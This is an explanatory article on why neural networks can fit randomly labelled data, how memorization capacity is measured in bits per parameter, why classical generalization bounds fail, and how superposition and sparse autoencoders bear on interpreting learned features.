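# Why neural networks can fit random noise, and why their features can mean nothing to people

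## What do fitting, noise and feature mean here?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, which a computer sets by working through examples. Such networks recognise objects in photographs, transcribe speech and generate text. The rules a network applies come from this training rather than from a programmer, so people have to study the trained network to find out what it has learned. Two findings make this harder. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues showed that several standard image classifiers can reach perfect or nearly perfect accuracy on training examples with random labels. Networks trained on ordinary data can also rely on patterns that predict well but that no person would recognise.

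### Training a network on CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10, a small and widely used dataset, can illustrate most of the ideas. It holds 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, each in one of ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship or truck. According to Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, 50,000 of the images are for training and 10,000 for testing, with exactly 1,000 test images in each class.

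A computer stores each of these images as a list of 3,072 numbers, with a red, a green and a blue value for each of 1,024 pixels. The simplest classifier in the lecture slides of Stanford CS231n (2025), a course on computer vision, multiplies these numbers by a table of weights, adds a constant for each class, and returns ten scores. It predicts the class with the highest score. The values that training adjusts are called parameters. This classifier has 30,720 weights and ten constants, so it has 30,730 parameters.

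A neural network puts more steps between the image and the scores. Its basic unit, the neuron, computes α(w · v + b). It multiplies its inputs v by weights w, adds the products and a constant b, and applies a fixed function α to the sum. Course notes from the University of British Columbia (UBC) give one choice for α, the ReLU, which replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's output as its input. A layer's activations are the numbers it outputs for a given image. They change with each image, while the parameters stay the same once training ends.

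Training usually starts from random parameters. The computer runs some training images through the network, compares the scores with the correct labels, and condenses the mismatch into one number, the loss. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton, in the *Nature* review *Deep learning* (2015), likened the weights to knobs, of which a typical system may have hundreds of millions. For each knob, the computer works out how much the error would rise or fall if the knob moved up by a tiny amount. The list of all these amounts is the gradient. Gradient descent then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

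new w = old w − η × (change in loss per unit change in w)

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. The computer repeats this many thousands of times and passes through the whole training set again and again. Nothing in the procedure mentions ears, wings or wheels. A network will come to respond to wheels only if doing so lowers the loss on the training images, and anything else that lowers the loss will do just as well.

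### Fitting and generalization

Training accuracy is the share of the 50,000 training images that the finished network classifies correctly. Test accuracy is the same share for the 10,000 images that it never trained on. A network fits the data if it reaches a high training accuracy, whatever its test accuracy. One network that Zhang and colleagues trained, a small version of the Inception design, had 1,649,402 parameters, or about 33 per training image. Without any of the usual measures against overfitting, it reached a training accuracy of 100% and a test accuracy of 85.75%, compared with 10% for guessing.

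Memorization means fitting individual training examples in a way that does not help on new ones. In the extreme case, a program could store all 50,000 training images with their labels and get a perfect training score by looking up each answer, but it would do no better than guessing on an image it had not stored. Storing every possible image is not feasible, because even greyscale thumbnails of 28 by 28 pixels have 256⁷⁸⁴ possibilities, which Dive into Deep Learning's *Model Selection, Underfitting, and Overfitting* notes is far more than the number of atoms in the universe. A network may memorize some examples and learn a general pattern from others, so "memorization" usually describes only part of what a network does.

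Generalization is accuracy on examples outside the training set. Measuring it exactly would take an endless supply of new photographs, so test accuracy is only an estimate. According to *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026), treating that estimate as the true figure can hide chance variation in the test set, repeated use of the same test images, and changes in where the data come from. The chance variation is small for CIFAR-10, where 10,000 test images and an accuracy near 86% give a standard error of about a third of a percentage point.

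"Generalization error" has two meanings. Zhang and colleagues use it for the gap between training error and test error, while the *Generalization* chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* uses it for the expected error on new data. The two are effectively the same when training error is zero, so the ambiguity matters little in experiments on noise.

### Patterns in a sample and patterns in its source

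If you toss a fair coin ten times, heads and tails will split unevenly about three times in four. The rule "always guess the more common side" will then be right on more than half of those ten tosses. Averaged over all outcomes, including even splits, it is right about 62% of the time. Dive into Deep Learning gives a shorter example in which six tosses produce two heads and four tails, so the rule has a training error of one third. The coin itself doesn't favor tails, so the rule's error on new tosses is still one half.

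A more flexible rule does better still on the sample. "Heads on tosses 1, 4, 5 and 9, tails on the rest" can match all ten results, and a rule of this form exists for each of the 1,024 sequences that ten tosses can produce. None of these rules helps predict the eleventh toss. With more tosses, the simple majority rule's score sinks towards 50%, which shows that the rule has no predictive power. More data doesn't reveal the same flaw in a list that can grow with it, because a list of 50,000 entries can match 50,000 tosses perfectly. How much a good fit shows therefore depends on how many different outcomes the family of rules could have matched. Dive into Deep Learning argues that if a family of models cannot fit arbitrary labels but one of its members fits the data, that model must have found a pattern. If the family can fit arbitrary labels, a low training error doesn't prove that the error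 on new data will be low or that it will be high.

The same distinction applies to photographs. Suppose each CIFAR-10 training image gets a new random label. Blue backgrounds will, by chance, be slightly more or less common among the 5,000 or so images now labelled "frog" than among the rest, and a network can use that difference to lower its loss. That difference won't carry over to the next batch of randomly labelled images. But if photographs of ships usually show water, that regularity comes from the source of the data and will hold for new photographs from the same source.

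"The same source" is a real restriction. The textbook's example is a model that predicts which patients will die, trained at one hospital in San Francisco and then applied at another in Massachusetts. A pattern can be genuine among the first hospital's patients but not hold among the second's. This failure differs from memorization, although both appear as a drop in accuracy.

### Random labels, random inputs and random weights

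Researchers use the word "random" for three experimental set-ups that answer different questions.

With random labels, the images are real but each one's class is chosen at random. Nothing in an image predicts its label beyond the training set, so a network that fits such data must have stored the labels image by image. The set-up therefore measures capacity, meaning how much arbitrary information a network can store through training. The images, the network and the training procedure can all stay the same as in ordinary training, which makes for a clean comparison. The Inception network above fitted random labels perfectly too, and then scored 9.78% on the test set. Zhang and colleagues also tried partial corruption, in which each image's label was replaced, with probability p, by a class drawn at random. A random draw sometimes picks the right class, so at p = 0.5 about 55% of the labels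 are still correct.

Zhang and colleagues replaced the photographs with random inputs to test whether fitting depends on the structure of natural images, such as the tendency of neighbouring pixels to belong to the same object. In one version, they shuffled the pixels of each image in a different random order. In another, they drew every pixel from a bell curve with the dataset's mean and variance. Shuffling preserves an image's overall mix of colours, so a faint real regularity may survive, but drawing new pixels removes even that.

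A third treatment applied one fixed rearrangement of pixels to every image in both the training and the test set. The results look like static to a person, but they are not noise. Every picture of a ship is scrambled in the same way, and undoing the scrambling would recover the original image exactly. Much of the confusion about what networks learn comes from assuming that data is noise because it looks like noise.

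A network with random weights has not been trained. It has not fitted any data, so studying it reveals nothing about memorization, but it is a useful control in studies of trained networks. If a method of analysis finds the same kind of structure in both the trained and the untrained network, that structure may come from the input data, the network's layout or the method itself, so the finding is not evidence of learning. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on the standards of evidence in interpretability research, note that automated scores for how interpretable a feature is can be high even on random structure.

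### What counts as a feature

A feature, in the broad sense, is a property of the input that a network computes and uses, whether or not people have a word for it. It could be whether an image contains a wheel, or a weighted sum of forty pixel values that happens to separate cats from dogs.

Researchers do not agree on what a feature is. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They found "any function of the input" too loose for their purposes, since it would count "cat plus car" as a feature just as much as "cat" or "car". They found "human-understandable concepts" too narrow, because if AlphaFold, the protein-folding system, found an important chemical structure, people might not understand it at first. They tentatively settled on properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and admitted that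 this was slightly circular. Joshi and colleagues list four other usages, in which a feature is a single neuron, a direction in the space of activations, an element of a learned dictionary, or a component of a circuit. Their own definition is purely geometric, and they leave whether a feature means anything to be tested by experiment.

The wide sense of "feature" has a similar advantage, because it doesn't rule out by definition that networks use features people cannot understand. Its drawback is that "the network has a feature for X" is a weak claim until someone shows that the network uses X to make its predictions. Adversarial perturbations can reveal that a network relies on properties people overlook. An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, too small for people to notice, that is chosen to change the network's prediction.

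### Superposition and polysemantic neurons

Some neurons stand for a single feature. Many others are polysemantic, which *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) defines as responding to many unrelated features. If a neuron fired for both cat faces and the fronts of cars, for example, its activation alone would not show which of the two was in the picture.

One explanation is based on the idea that each feature has its own direction in the space of a layer's outputs. A layer with d neurons outputs d numbers, which give a point in d-dimensional space. The layer can represent several features at once by adding their directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. At most d directions can be exactly at right angles to one another, so a layer that stores more than d features has to use overlapping directions, which is called superposition.

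Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this with a small network that had five features of unequal importance and only two dimensions to store them in. When all the features were active most of the time, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, arranged in two opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as the points of a pentagon.

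Neighbouring directions in the pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature with strength 1 also registers at about 0.31 along each neighbouring direction, as if those features were faintly present. Along the two directions further away it registers at −0.81, and a ReLU turns that into zero. This interference does little damage while features are rare, because two of them seldom occur together. It is also weaker in spaces with many dimensions, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Elhage and colleagues called it "very unclear" what to generalize from their toy networks to real ones.

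Superposition and polysemanticity are related but different. A layer with far more features than neurons cannot give each feature its own neuron, and *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) derives polysemantic neurons from that count alone. But neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. If a layer has two neurons and two features, one along (1, 1) and the other along (1, −1), the feature directions are perpendicular, yet both neurons respond to both features.

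### Sparse autoencoders

If features are overlapping directions, reading neurons one at a time is the wrong way to find them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It rewrites each activation vector x, the list of numbers that a layer outputs, as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ, with few of the zⱼ different from zero

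Each dⱼ is a direction that stays the same for every input, and each zⱼ measures how strongly direction j is present in x. The SAE's encoder computes the zⱼ from x. Its decoder holds the directions and adds them up, usually with a constant vector, to reconstruct x. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) describe the standard training recipe in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. Training minimises the squared difference between x and its reconstruction, plus a penalty on the total size of the zⱼ that pushes most of them to zero. For one layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, they trained SAEs with 73,728 directions, 32 times the number of dimensions in the layer, and aimed for between 80 and 320 active at a time.

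People then inspect the inputs on which a given zⱼ is large and try to name what those inputs have in common. This procedure assumes that the learned directions correspond to features that the first network uses. The training objective does not guarantee this, because it rewards only sparse and accurate reconstruction. Joshi and colleagues point out that an SAE yields one sparse description of the activations, without proof that the description is unique.

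### Two claims to keep apart

One claim is that networks can fit noise, and the other is that features learned from real data can be unrecognisable to people. The second doesn't follow from the first, because a network that can fit meaningless patterns in random data may not do so in real data.

A network's ability to fit random labels does not show that its features mean nothing to people. It shows what the network can store when there is nothing general to learn. Given the true labels, the same network might still classify ships by their hulls. A model with less capacity to fit random labels could also use features that mean nothing to people. The linear classifier with 30,730 parameters has far less of this capacity than the Inception network, but it could still rely on a weighting of pixels that predicts the class of new photographs and resembles nothing people have a name for. Such a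 pattern would come from the source of the data, and random labels have no such pattern behind them. Zhao (2026) likewise argues in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a survey of deep learning theory, that interpretability and robustness raise questions that generalization theory cannot answer on its own. Evidence that features can mean nothing to people has to come from examining the features used by networks that learned from real data.

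## How well do networks fit random data?

Testing whether networks can fit noise is fairly easy, because the experimenter makes the noise and knows that it contains no pattern. Zhang and colleagues adapted a randomization test from statistics. They trained a network on the real data, then trained a network of the same design, with the same settings, on a copy with random labels. Training on the copy should have failed or slowed substantially because there was nothing to learn, and they were surprised at how little changed.

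### Random labels on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Zhang and colleagues used three designs on CIFAR-10. Two were Inception and AlexNet, convolutional networks that apply the same small filters at every position in an image. The researchers shrank both to suit the small images, and also tried Inception without batch normalization, a step that rescales each layer's outputs during training. The third was a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which connects every neuron to every output of the previous layer, so its structure doesn't indicate which pixels are adjacent.

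Zhang and colleagues trained all the networks with stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from a small batch of images instead of the whole training set. The learning rate started at 0.1 for Inception and 0.01 for the others, and fell by 5% after each pass through the data. They used the same settings for the random labels. The results below come from runs without weight decay or altered copies of the images, two common ways to reduce overfitting.

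| Network | Parameters | True labels: training / test accuracy | Random labels: training / test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1,649,402 | 100% / 85.75% | 100% / 9.78% |
| Inception without batch normalization | 1,649,402 | 100% / 82.00% | 100% / 10.12% |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 100% / 76.07% | 99.82% / 9.86% |
| MLP, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100% / 52.39% | 100% / 10.48% |
| MLP, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 100% / 50.51% | 99.34% / 10.61% |

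Every network fitted the random labels almost as well as the real ones, but those trained on random labels did no better than guessing on the test set. When trained on the real labels, the MLPs generalized far worse than Inception, yet the larger MLP and Inception both fitted the random labels perfectly. How well a network fits random labels is therefore a poor predictor of how well it will generalize.

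The networks also fit the other four of the six conditions: partly corrupted labels, both kinds of shuffled pixels, and pixels drawn from a bell curve. With random labels, the loss took longer to start falling. It did eventually fall, because each image kept the same label on every pass, and once it started, it fell quickly. The loss started falling sooner when the images themselves were noise. Zhang and colleagues suggest that noise images lie further apart than photographs from the same class, which would make it easier to give them arbitrary labels.

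Inception fitted the training labels perfectly whatever fraction of them was corrupted. As that fraction grew, its test error rose steadily towards 90%, the error rate of guessing. At intermediate levels of corruption, the network still learned from the remaining signal while also memorizing the wrong labels.

ImageNet was a harder test, with 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 classes. A full-sized Inception V3 reached 95.20% training accuracy on random labels and 99.53% on the real ones. Its test accuracy was 59.80% after training on real labels and 0.11% after training on random ones, close to the 0.1% expected from guessing. Zhang and colleagues had not tuned any settings for the random labels and thought some tuning would probably have produced a perfect fit.

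AlexNet was the one clear exception. It failed to converge on random CIFAR-10 labels when trained with weight decay, which pulls all the weights towards zero, although it fitted the real labels perfectly with weight decay too. Inception and the MLPs still fitted random labels with weight decay. Inception V3 also reached 91.18% accuracy on randomly labelled ImageNet with both weight decay and dropout, which switches off a random share of a layer's outputs at each training step. These measures can therefore prevent memorization in some set-ups, but not in general.

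### Why this undid older accounts of generalization

Statistical learning theory traditionally explained generalization by limits on what a model could have fitted. Rademacher complexity turns such a limit into a number. Take m training inputs and two classes, written +1 and −1. Give each input xᵢ a label σᵢ by tossing a coin, and find the function h in the family H that agrees best with these labels. The complexity is the average result over all possible coin tosses:

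R(H) = average over σ of [ max over h in H of (1/m) Σ σᵢ h(xᵢ) ]

Each product σᵢ h(xᵢ) is 1 if the function agrees with the label and −1 otherwise, so the quantity in brackets is twice the best accuracy minus one. A family that can match every labelling has a complexity of 1, while a family with only one function has a complexity of 0 because that function is right half the time on average. The family that contains only "always heads" and "always tails" can match about 62% of ten tosses on average, which gives a complexity of about 0.25. With 50,000 tosses, the complexity falls to about 0.004.

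Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026), in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, state the standard bound that uses this number. With probability at least 1 − δ, every function in the family satisfies

error on new data ≤ training error + R(H) + 3 √( ln(2/δ) / 2m )

With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the last term is about 0.018. For the two coin-toss rules, the bound guarantees that the error on new tosses exceeds the training error by at most about 0.022. For a family of networks that can fit any labels, the training error is 0 and the complexity is 1, so the bound guarantees an error of at most 1.018. This rules nothing out, because no error rate can exceed 1. A complexity of 0.5 would also be too high, because the bound would still allow an error rate of 0.5, which random guessing achieves.

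Zhang and colleagues inferred this complexity without computing it. Its definition averages over every two-class labelling, whereas their networks fitted particular random labellings with ten or a thousand classes. They argued that the same results should hold for related two-class problems, and that the complexity is therefore close to 1. Imperfect training doesn't weaken this inference, because it can only make the best possible fit look worse than it is.

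A simpler argument applies to many other bounds. Inception was trained with the same design and procedure on real labels and on random ones, and it reached zero training error both times, but its test error was 14.25% with the real labels and 90.22% with the random ones. A bound on test error computed only from what the two runs had in common must hold for both, so it can't be much below 90%. Zhang and colleagues generalized this argument when they republished the paper about four years later as *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*, writing that a proposed measure of generalization cannot be a good one if it comes out the same for natural and randomized data.

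Bounds based on the VC dimension fail in much the same way. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that a family of functions can label in every possible way, and the bounds are informative only when the training set is much larger than that number. A family that can produce every labelling of 50,000 images has a VC dimension of at least 50,000, so the bounds are uninformative for a training set of that size. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can represent any labelling of n inputs, each made up of d numbers.

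Uniform stability measures how much a training algorithm's predictions can change, in the worst case, when one training example is replaced. This worst case doesn't depend on whether the labels are real or random, so it can't explain the difference between the two runs. An algorithm that fits random labels isn't stable in this sense anyway, because if you change the label of one image and retrain, the prediction for that image changes too. Weaker definitions of stability take the data into account, but the weakest is equivalent to bounding the generalization error, which is what needed explaining.

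The usual measures against overfitting cannot be the main explanation either. With weight decay and randomly cropped training images, Inception's test accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 89.05%, only about three points higher than without them. On ImageNet, switching off all such measures lowered test accuracy by 18 points, but the network still classified most test images correctly.

None of this rules out bounds that depend on the labels or on the particular solution that training finds. The republished paper lists several kinds of tighter bounds and studies of how the training algorithm favours some solutions over others, but it still describes a full mathematical account as challenging. *Just How Flexible are Neural Networks in Practice?* (Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) presents one measure that does pass the randomization test. It compares the number of correctly labelled images a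 network can fit with the number of randomly labelled images it can fit. A larger difference predicted better generalization.

Reducing a network's capacity to memorize doesn't always improve its test accuracy. Becker and colleagues attached an extra output layer to networks that were learning real labels, and trained this layer to predict random labels from the network's final activations. They used the layer's accuracy as a practical stand-in for Rademacher complexity. For a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, this accuracy was about 70%. When they penalised the network for making these predictions possible, it fell to chance, and test accuracy on ImageNet rose by 1.5 points to 68.5%. For a convolutional network on CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes, the same penalty removed memorization but lowered test accuracy. A lower complexity tightens the theoretical bound on error but doesn't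 necessarily reduce the error itself.

### How much did the networks have to store?

A label drawn at random from ten classes carries log₂(10), or about 3.32, bits of information. *The Information Complexity of Learning Tasks, their Structure and their Distance* (2019) explains that N random labels from K classes carry about N log₂ K bits, because typical random labels have no shorter description. The random labels for CIFAR-10 therefore carry 50,000 × 3.32 ≈ 166,000 bits, or about 21 kilobytes, which is 0.10 bits for each of Inception's 1,649,402 parameters. A perfect fit to the random ImageNet labels would have required about 12.8 million bits.

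*MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) uses a counting argument to put a lower bound on the size of a network that could store this much. If each of W parameters takes up b bits, the network has at most 2^(bW) different settings. There are K^N ways to label N inputs, and each needs its own setting, so bW must be at least N log₂ K. With 32-bit parameters, any network that can fit every labelling of CIFAR-10 needs at least 5,191 parameters. Inception had over 300 times as many. The argument doesn't show that a network near the minimum exists, or that gradient descent could find the right setting if it did.

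The 0.10 bits figure is therefore how much Inception stored, and its capacity may have been much higher. Each of the CIFAR-10 networks had at least 24 parameters per training image, so the experiments did not come close to testing the limit.

Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, looked for the limit by training convolutional networks of eight widths on between 3,125 and 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. Networks of many widths could fit the real labels. Random labels required wider networks as the dataset grew, and random pixels were the hardest to fit. With a fixed batch size and learning rate, doubling the number of images required about 1.3 times the width for random labels and 1.4 to 1.6 times for random pixels. The number of parameters in these networks grows roughly with the square of the width, so random labels required about 1.7 times the parameters and random pixels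 2 to 2.6 times. These figures are rough because each combination of settings had only one run.

In some runs, Attri and Guth raised the batch size and learning rate along with the dataset size, and a network with nearly ten million parameters failed to memorize 12,500 or more random-pixel images within 100 passes through the data. So pixel noise isn't always easier to fit than randomly labelled photographs, although Zhang and colleagues found that the loss started falling sooner on the noise.

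Attri and Guth's timings agree with the earlier finding that random labels slow training only by a small factor. According to the curves they fitted, their network took about 12 passes through the full dataset to reach 95% training accuracy on real labels, and about 36 on random ones. With only 3,125 randomly labelled images it took nearly 60 passes, so the network needed more repetitions of each image when there were fewer images. Attri and Guth don't know why. A larger dataset means more updates per pass, but this can't be the whole reason, because larger datasets also needed fewer passes when the number of updates per pass stayed about the same.

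Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues measured the limit more directly. They trained a network on a small sample, restarted it on a larger one if it reached 100% training accuracy, and continued until it could no longer fit every image. They also checked that training had converged, so that a failure didn't just reflect stopping too early. Their main dataset had 20 million synthetic images in ten classes. With random labels, the networks could fit significantly fewer images than they had parameters, and this number grew roughly in proportion to the parameter count. Each label carries 3.32 bits, so their capacity was below 3.32 bits per parameter. Convolutional networks fit more images per parameter than MLPs or vision transformers, even with random labels.

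### Capacity in transformers

Researchers have made more precise measurements on transformers, the type of network behind most current language models. In *How much can language models memorize?*, Morris and colleagues estimated that GPT-style models can memorize about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained models on random sequences, so anything a model learned about a particular sequence had to be memorization.

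Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, adapted this method to random labels. If there are V possible labels, then someone with no other information needs log₂ V bits to specify each one. A trained network that gives the correct label a probability p reduces this to −log₂ p bits, and the saving counts as stored information:

stored bits = Σ (log₂ V + log₂ pᵢ)

With ten possible labels, a network that gives the correct one a probability of 0.1 has stored nothing about it. A probability of 0.5 counts as 2.32 bits, and certainty counts as the maximum of 3.32. Song and Ye trained small transformers with between 5,550 and 20,658 parameters on datasets of eight sizes and recorded the most that each network stored. This amount rose by about 0.785 bits for each additional parameter.

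Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much factual knowledge language models can store. They generated biographies of fictional people with random birth dates, universities, employers and other attributes, then calculated the minimum number of bits a model must have stored to recall these attributes as accurately as it did. Models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when each appeared 100 times. Reducing the precision of each parameter to 8 bits did not lower the capacity, so at that precision the facts took up about a quarter of the memory. Reducing the precision to 4 bits cut the capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter.

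In *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) searched for the smallest one-layer transformer that could recall every fact in a dataset. Each fact had the form "the capital of France is Paris", but with the answer chosen at random. As the number of facts grew from 45 to 49,920, the required width grew only logarithmically, from about 3 to 19. At the largest size, the transformer's layers had 4,617 parameters.

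The facts contain about 700,000 bits, or 152 for each of those parameters, but this figure leaves out the embedding table, which holds a list of adjustable numbers for each entity and relation. The table grew with the dataset and made up 99% of all parameters at the largest size. With the table included, the capacity was between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per parameter for all datasets of 1,560 facts or more, close to Allen-Zhu and Li's result. The logarithmic growth applies to width, and doesn't mean that a network can store exponentially more information in the same number of parameters.

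### Why the estimates differ

Part of the difference comes from training. Song and Ye used dropout and strong weight decay, and Becker and colleagues found that both reduced memorization in an image network. These methods probably help explain the low figure of 0.785, though Song and Ye's networks were also very small. Basareh and colleagues showed their networks each fact up to 40,000 times and tuned many more settings than earlier studies. When they tuned only the learning rate and batch size, the required width grew much faster with the number of facts.

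The studies also count different things. Song and Ye counted only one label for each input of four random tokens (the units of text that a model reads), not anything the network stored about the input itself. Morris and colleagues measured how much the network stored about whole sequences. Basareh and colleagues required perfect recall, so a network that recalled 99% of the facts would have failed, whereas Song and Ye's formula counts partial knowledge.

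*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) shows how much the choice of measure can matter. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that researchers train while the rest of a model stays fixed. An adapter on the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B stored at least 2.00 bits per parameter, but on the smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B, the result for the largest dataset was zero. The smaller model's adapter had learned the general statistics of the random sequences, which reduced the average number of bits needed to describe a new one from 1,068 to about 840. But the measure counted only training sequences that took fewer than 704 bits to describe, and none did.

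Inception is hard to compare with transformers. The random CIFAR-10 labels would have filled less than 3% of its capacity at 3.6 bits per parameter, or about 13% at 0.785 bits. But neither bits-per-parameter estimate comes from an image network, and a convolutional network uses its parameters differently, applying each filter across the whole image. Inception also has to tell 50,000 photographs apart by their pixels before it can attach a label to each, while Basareh and colleagues' transformers received every entity as a separate symbol with its own row of parameters.

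The capacity of a given image network, measured in bits, may depend on the task. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues varied the number of classes in CIFAR-100 by merging them, and found that networks could fit more randomly labelled images when there were more classes, even though each label then carried more information.

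## Why is noise easy to fit?

Noise can be easy to fit even without a neural network. In a space with enough dimensions, a flat surface can divide a small set of points in every possible way, so some division always matches the labels, even if they are random. Neural networks can also store an arbitrary list of labels in their weights, and gradient descent can find such a fit from random starting weights if the network is wide enough.

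### A small sample always has a separating pattern

Take N points, each described by d numbers, and label each one +1 or −1. There are 2^N ways to do this. A linear classifier without a constant term computes w · x and predicts +1 if the result is positive and −1 if it is negative. Its boundary is a line through the origin in two dimensions, a plane in three, and a flat surface of the same kind, also called a plane below, in more. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, counted the labellings that such planes can produce:

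L(N, d) = 2 × Σ (N − 1 choose k), with k running from 0 to d − 1

Here (n choose k) is the number of ways to pick k items from n, which is zero if k is larger than n. Cover and Efron's *Geometrical Probability and Random Points on a Hypersphere* credits Steiner with the two- and three-dimensional cases of this result in 1826, and Schläfli with the general case later in the century.

In two dimensions the formula gives 2N. We can check this by drawing a line through the origin, calling one side positive, and rotating the line a full turn. The line crosses each point twice, and each crossing changes one label, so it produces 2N labellings. For three points, that is six of the eight possible labellings.

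Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives the general formula by adding one point at a time. Suppose planes can already produce some labelling of N points, and a new point arrives. If one of those planes passes exactly through the new point, a tiny tilt puts the point on either side, so both of its labels are possible. Otherwise only one is. Forcing a plane through a given point uses up one dimension of freedom, so L(N, d − 1) of the old labellings leave the new label open. The total is therefore

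L(N + 1, d) = L(N, d) + L(N, d − 1)

With d = 5, planes can produce all 32 labellings of five points. Of these, 30 leave the label of a sixth point open, so planes can produce 62 of the 64 labellings of six points. The share then falls quickly:

| Points (d = 5) | Possible labellings | Labellings a plane can produce | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 32 | 100% |
| 6 | 64 | 62 | 97% |
| 8 | 256 | 198 | 77% |
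| 10 | 1,024 | 512 | 50% |
| 15 | 32,768 | 2,942 | 9% |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 10,072 | 1% |

The count requires the points to be in general position, which means that no d of them are linearly dependent. Points drawn at random from a bell curve meet this condition with probability 1. The count is the same for every arrangement of the points that meets it.

The share is exactly one half at N = 2d, for every d. The formula divided by 2^N is the probability that N − 1 tosses of a fair coin give fewer than d heads. With 2d − 1 tosses, fewer than d heads means more tails than heads, which happens half the time. Cover therefore put the capacity of a linear classifier at two random labels per weight, which agreed with earlier experiments by Koford and Brown.

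In high dimensions, the share of labellings that planes can produce drops abruptly from nearly all to almost none as the number of images grows. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so if the images are in general position, planes can produce half of the two-class labellings of 6,144 images. They can produce about 97% of the labellings of 6,000 images, but only about 2.5% of the labellings of 6,300. A linear classifier that works directly on pixels therefore has almost no chance of fitting random labels on all 50,000 training images.

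Adding dimensions computed from the existing inputs solves this problem. Cover extended the count to curved boundaries by replacing each input with a longer list of quantities computed from it. A plane in the space of these lists corresponds to a curved surface in the original space, and the formula still holds if d is the length of the new list. The 3,072 pixel values, all their squares and pairwise products, and a constant make a list of 4,723,201 quantities. If the lists for the 50,000 training images are linearly independent, a plane in that space can produce any labelling of those images.

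The last layer of a neural network is a linear classifier too, and its inputs are the activations of the layer below. If that layer has more neurons than there are training images, the last layer can usually fit any labels, even if the earlier layers are untrained. In a related experiment with real labels, Zhang and colleagues passed CIFAR-10 images through a convolutional network with 32,000 random filters, then fitted the training labels exactly by solving a system of linear equations. The test error was 17%. So a network can fit its training data, and even generalize somewhat, without learning any features.

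A separating plane may give very little information about the next point. The training points leave a new point's label undecided when some planes that fit them put it on one side and others put it on the other. Cover calculated that if all separable labellings are equally likely, this happens with probability L(N, d − 1) / L(N, d). For d = 5, the probability is 94% after five training points, 51% after ten and 23% after twenty. The calculation leaves out the tendency of real examples of a class to cluster and the preference of training methods for some planes over others, both of which help in practice.

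### Weights that store a list of labels

A network with one hidden layer can fit any labels even if it reduces each input to a single number first. Zhang and colleagues' network of 2n + d weights works this way. For n distinct inputs, it computes

c(z) = Σ wⱼ max(a · z − bⱼ, 0), with j running from 1 to n

The vector a, which contains d numbers, projects every input onto a line. Almost any direction works, as long as no two inputs project to the same point. We can sort the inputs by their projections x₁ < x₂ < … < xₙ and place one threshold just before each, so that b₁ < x₁ < b₂ < x₂ < … < bₙ < xₙ. Each hidden neuron's output is zero up to its threshold and rises steadily after it. Only the first neuron is active at the first input, the first two are active at the second, and all n are active at the last.

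This makes it possible to find the output weights one at a time. Suppose the projections are 1, 2 and 3, the thresholds are 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, and the labels are 1, −1 and 1. The three equations are

0.5w₁ = 1

1.5w₁ + 0.5w₂ = −1

2.5w₁ + 1.5w₂ + 0.5w₃ = 1

The first equation gives w₁ = 2. The second then becomes 3 + 0.5w₂ = −1, so w₂ = −8, and the third becomes 5 − 12 + 0.5w₃ = 1, so w₃ = 16. Mathematicians call such a system triangular because each equation adds one new unknown. It always has a solution because each new unknown has a nonzero coefficient.

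If the last label is −1 instead, the first two weights stay the same and w₃ becomes 12. Changing an earlier label can also alter the later weights, because those weights must compensate for the change. Once the thresholds are fixed, the output weights encode only the list of labels, and the network's behavior on other inputs is a by-product of fitting them. For a new input with projection 4, the network outputs 11 with the original labels and 5 with the changed one. Both outputs are positive, even though the nearest training example in the second case has the label −1.

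For the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, the construction uses 103,072 weights, about a sixteenth as many as the small Inception network. It needs 50,000 neurons in one layer, but Zhang and colleagues also showed how to spread them over several narrower layers. They divide the line into intervals, assign the inputs in each interval to a different layer, and add a selector that passes on the right layer's output. For n inputs and k layers, each layer needs roughly n/k neurons. They obtained the weights by solving equations, not by training, so the proof shows that a perfect fit exists but not that trained networks store labels this way.

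### How few weights are enough?

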